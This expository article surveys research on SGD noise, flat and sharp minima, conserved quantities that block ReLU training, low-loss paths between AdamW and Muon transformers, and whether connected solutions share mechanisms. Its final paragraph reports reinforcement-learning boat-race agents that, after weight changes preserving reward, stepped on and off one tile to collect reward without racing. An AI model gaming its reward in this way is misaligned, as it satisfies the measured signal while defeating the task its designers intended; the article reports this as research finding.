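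Noise can push SGD towards sharp regions as well as flat ones. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model in which the amount of label noise differs by direction. In this model, SGD moves along the set of minima to the place where the gradient fluctuates least, which can be much sharper than other minima. The direction of the push therefore depends on the structure of the noise as well as on the curvature.

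### When a run settles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when an MNIST network settles into one region. They took checkpoints from an SGD run and continued each one with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. Each checkpoint therefore descended into the valley it was already in. Early checkpoints led to networks that misclassified different test images. After what they call the freezing time, all checkpoints led to networks with nearly the same errors.

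Before freezing, later checkpoints led to flatter solutions with lower test loss. In 20 runs at each combination of learning rate and batch size, stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions on average.

In most settings, freezing happened by the time training accuracy first reached 100%. Most moves between valleys therefore happened while the network was still making training errors, so they did not connect one solution to another. Yang and colleagues call the valleys distinct because they found loss barriers on interpolation paths between the final networks, but curved paths without barriers could still connect them.

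Di Carlo and colleagues found a related pattern when they repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment on copies of a network that share their early training. With longer shared training, the loss barrier on the straight line between the finished copies disappeared while the rise in curvature remained. This happened with both ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that loss barriers matter most early in training and curvature matters more later.

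### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

Training can also miss a path when there is no noise at all. Gradient flow is the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In a ReLU network, it keeps one quantity fixed for every hidden neuron:

c = |w|² − |a|²

Here w holds the neuron's incoming weights, including any bias, and a holds its outgoing weights. The reason is the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying w by 1 + s and dividing a by 1 + s leaves the loss unchanged, so for very small s

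w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a = 0

Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate equal to minus its gradient, so c changes at −2 times the left-hand side. The left-hand side is zero, so each c keeps the value set by the starting weights, and training stays on the surface in weight space defined by those values.

That surface can be disconnected. Suppose the network has one output, so a is a single number. If c = −0.1, then a² = |w|² + 0.1, so |a| is always at least about 0.32 and a cannot change sign. If c = 0.1, a can pass through zero when |w|² = 0.1.

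Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, count the surface's components for networks with one hidden layer, one output and at least two inputs. If n neurons have negative c, the surface has 2^n components, one for each combination of signs of their outgoing weights. Treating rescaled and reordered networks as equivalent reduces this to n + 1 components, one for each possible number of positive signs.

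Two solutions on different components of the surface may still be connected by a path of solutions that leaves the surface, but gradient flow cannot follow that path. Rescaling a neuron before training can remove this obstruction without changing the network's function. For example, a neuron with |w| = 0.5 and a = 0.6 has c = |w|² − a² = −0.11. Doubling w and halving a gives c = 0.91, which allows the outgoing weight to change sign.

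Nurisso and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, which requires at least one negative outgoing weight. When both outgoing weights started positive and both values of c were −0.1, the network could not learn the function. Changing one neuron's c to +0.1 allowed its outgoing weight to change sign, and the network learned the function. They also trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons to classify breast cancer data, using 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive c increased.

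### Bottlenecks in deeper networks

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any feed-forward ReLU network. The equations contain only squared weights, so reversing the sign of one weight gives another point on the surface. Any continuous path between the two points has to pass through a point where that weight is zero. The paper shows that the surface is connected exactly when, for each weight, the equations still have a solution with that weight set to zero.

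This condition can fail only if the network has a bottleneck neuron, a hidden neuron with just one incoming or one outgoing connection. A fully connected ten-class classifier with several inputs and several neurons in each hidden layer has none, so its surface is always connected. In a similar network with a single output, every neuron in the last hidden layer is a bottleneck, and the surface is connected exactly when none of those neurons has a negative c.

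In networks with fewer connections, whether a bottleneck's outgoing weight can change sign can also depend on the neurons that feed into the bottleneck. In one example, the bottleneck has c = 3, and two neurons that reach the output only through it have c = 1 and c = θ² − 6, where θ is the starting value of one weight. The three values add up to θ² − 2. When θ = 1, the sum is negative, so the bottleneck's outgoing weight cannot change sign even though its own c is positive, and the network fails to learn −(x₁ + x₂). When θ = √3, the sum is positive and the network learns this function.

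The same obstruction can stop larger networks from learning. Nurisso and colleagues trained one network to tell MNIST digits of 5 and above from smaller ones, and another to tell cats from dogs using features from a pretrained vision transformer. For each task, they compared four initializations that differed only in the last hidden layer's outgoing weights. Training failed only when that layer had negative c and its outgoing weights were all negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a network with those signs cannot predict both classes. With such an initialization, a ten-layer network with half a million weights also failed to learn to add two numbers.

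This obstruction is very unlikely in wide networks with a standard initialisation. Suppose a layer has d inputs and m neurons, its incoming weights have variance 2/d, and its outgoing weights have variance 2/m. Then |w|² is close to 2 when d is large. With 100 neurons, c would be negative only if an outgoing weight were about ten standard deviations from zero.

### How well practical training conserves them

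Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so c can drift. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) shows that the error in such conserved quantities scales with the learning rate. The drift can become large at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature reaches 2 divided by the learning rate and the weights start to oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies this in a model with two weights, u and v, whose product must equal a target. The difference u² − v² moves towards zero while the weights oscillate, but it generally stops changing before it reaches zero, when the oscillation ends.

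Sampling noise also affects which solution SGD reaches. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) concludes that SGD moves along symmetry directions to a point where different sources of gradient noise balance. The starting weights do not affect where this point is, although they strongly affect where noiseless gradient descent ends. SGD is therefore more likely to reach some solutions than others with the same training loss, as *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) points out.

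*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks trained with an idealised, continuous version of Adam, except when each layer has a single weight.

Weight decay also changes c, but under gradient flow it does not remove the obstruction. With a penalty of strength β, as before, c changes at a rate of −2βc, so it shrinks towards zero without changing sign. A negative c therefore still prevents a single outgoing weight from crossing zero.

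### Paths between different optimisers

AdamW and Muon favour different solutions. AdamW implicitly limits the size of each weight, while Muon limits each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Zhang and colleagues tested whether low-loss paths preserve such differences. They trained GPT-2 language models with about 30 or 50 million weights on five text datasets.

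Two transformers were joined by first aligning the second with the first, using the symmetries of transformers, and then training a path with one bend between them. For models trained with the same optimiser, the barrier in validation loss after alignment was between 0.18 and 0.45 along straight lines and between 0.01 and 0.06 along the bent paths. Because of the alignment, each path ends at an equivalent copy of the second model instead of the model itself.

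Zhang and colleagues also measured the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A matrix with ten equal singular values has a stable rank of 10. If one of them is ten times larger than the other nine, the stable rank is only 1.09. Along paths between models trained with the same optimiser, the stable rank and the overall pattern of singular values changed little. Between an AdamW model and a Muon model, the stable rank rose steadily while the loss stayed almost level:

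| Position on the path | Stable rank | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AdamW) | 60.6 | 3.51 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 3.53 |
| 0.3 | 77.8 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 3.53 |
| 0.7 | 108.1 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 123.3 | 3.52 |
| 1 (Muon) | 139.9 | 3.48 |

At a loss threshold of about 3.55, these two optimisers' solutions are not in separate components, at least after alignment. In Zhang and colleagues' narrow network with 2^d components, by contrast, every path between the AdamW and Muon solutions crosses a barrier. The steady stable rank on same-optimiser paths fits their theorem that each optimiser's solutions are connected in wide enough networks. But it does not prove that the paths stay within that optimiser's limits, because scaling a matrix changes its largest singular value but not its stable rank.

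Zhang and colleagues also tested the models in the middle of the mixed paths on a different kind of text, from a dataset they had not used for training. The loss was lower than a linear interpolation between the two endpoint losses, though the middle models were not necessarily better than both endpoints.

### Do connected solutions compute the same thing?

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained networks to solve the same task using different information. They added to each CIFAR-10 image a small box whose position indicated the correct class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to rely on the box. Another, trained on images without boxes, relied on the picture and ignored any box. Both networks were accurate when the boxes were correctly placed, but moving the boxes to random positions greatly reduced the first network's accuracy and hardly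 affected the second's.

Lubana and colleagues define two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. By this definition, the two ResNets had different mechanisms. Loss on images with correctly placed boxes still stayed low along a curved path between them with one trained middle point, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after neuron matching. Such a curved path is expected in a sufficiently wide network, because theorems like Nguyen's show that all low-loss networks are connected, whatever mechanisms they use.

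The training data determine which mechanisms count as solutions. If the training set also contained images with randomly placed boxes, a network that relied only on the box would misclassify many of them and so would no longer be a solution.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must differ in mechanism if a barrier remains on the straight line between them after accounting for symmetries. The conjecture is hard to test because a barrier may also remain when the matching method has missed a better alignment. Networks that differ in mechanism need not have a barrier between them. In a linear model, for example, every point on the straight line between two exact solutions is also a solution, even if the two rely on different inputs.

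The link between barriers and mechanisms has a practical use. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning left the networks dependent on the boxes. A second method raised the loss along the straight line between the new and original weights, and trained the new network to represent images with and without boxes similarly. The table gives test accuracy for both methods, with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate.

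| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct box | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Randomly placed box | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box on an unrelated picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The last row shows how strongly each network follows the box when the picture no longer matches the box. A network that ignores the box should score about 10%, chance level for ten classes.

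Networks can also change internally while their outputs stay nearly the same. During one of Huang and colleagues' null-space walks, the recurrent network's fixed memory states gave way to drifting activity, but the remembered digits stayed stable because most of the drift was in directions that don't affect the output. Some of the steered walks led to networks with weaknesses that did not show up on the original task. One recovered less well from disturbances to its internal activity, and another gradually lost its memories during long periods without input.

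The walks in a vision transformer produced a larger internal change. Huang and colleagues kept the outputs nearly constant on 512 photographs while making the internal representations as different as possible from the original ones. The length of the weight vector changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. By the CKA measure, the new representations were less similar to the original ones than those of seven other trained models were, and less similar even than those of an untrained transformer. The image pairs that the new network represented as most alike still shared content and colour but were no longer especially similar in layout.

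CKA counts even activity that the output layer ignores, so a low score does not prove that the network uses different evidence to choose its labels. Lubana and colleagues test this more directly with altered images. The walks also preserve the outputs only approximately and only on a finite set of inputs, so the networks may disagree on other inputs.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning and found that agents with similar reward could behave differently. In a simulated boat race, an agent is supposed to circle a track, but it is rewarded only for entering certain tiles in the right direction. The researchers started with ten agents that followed the track and changed their weights while keeping the reward roughly the same. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, which earned reward without any progress around the track.
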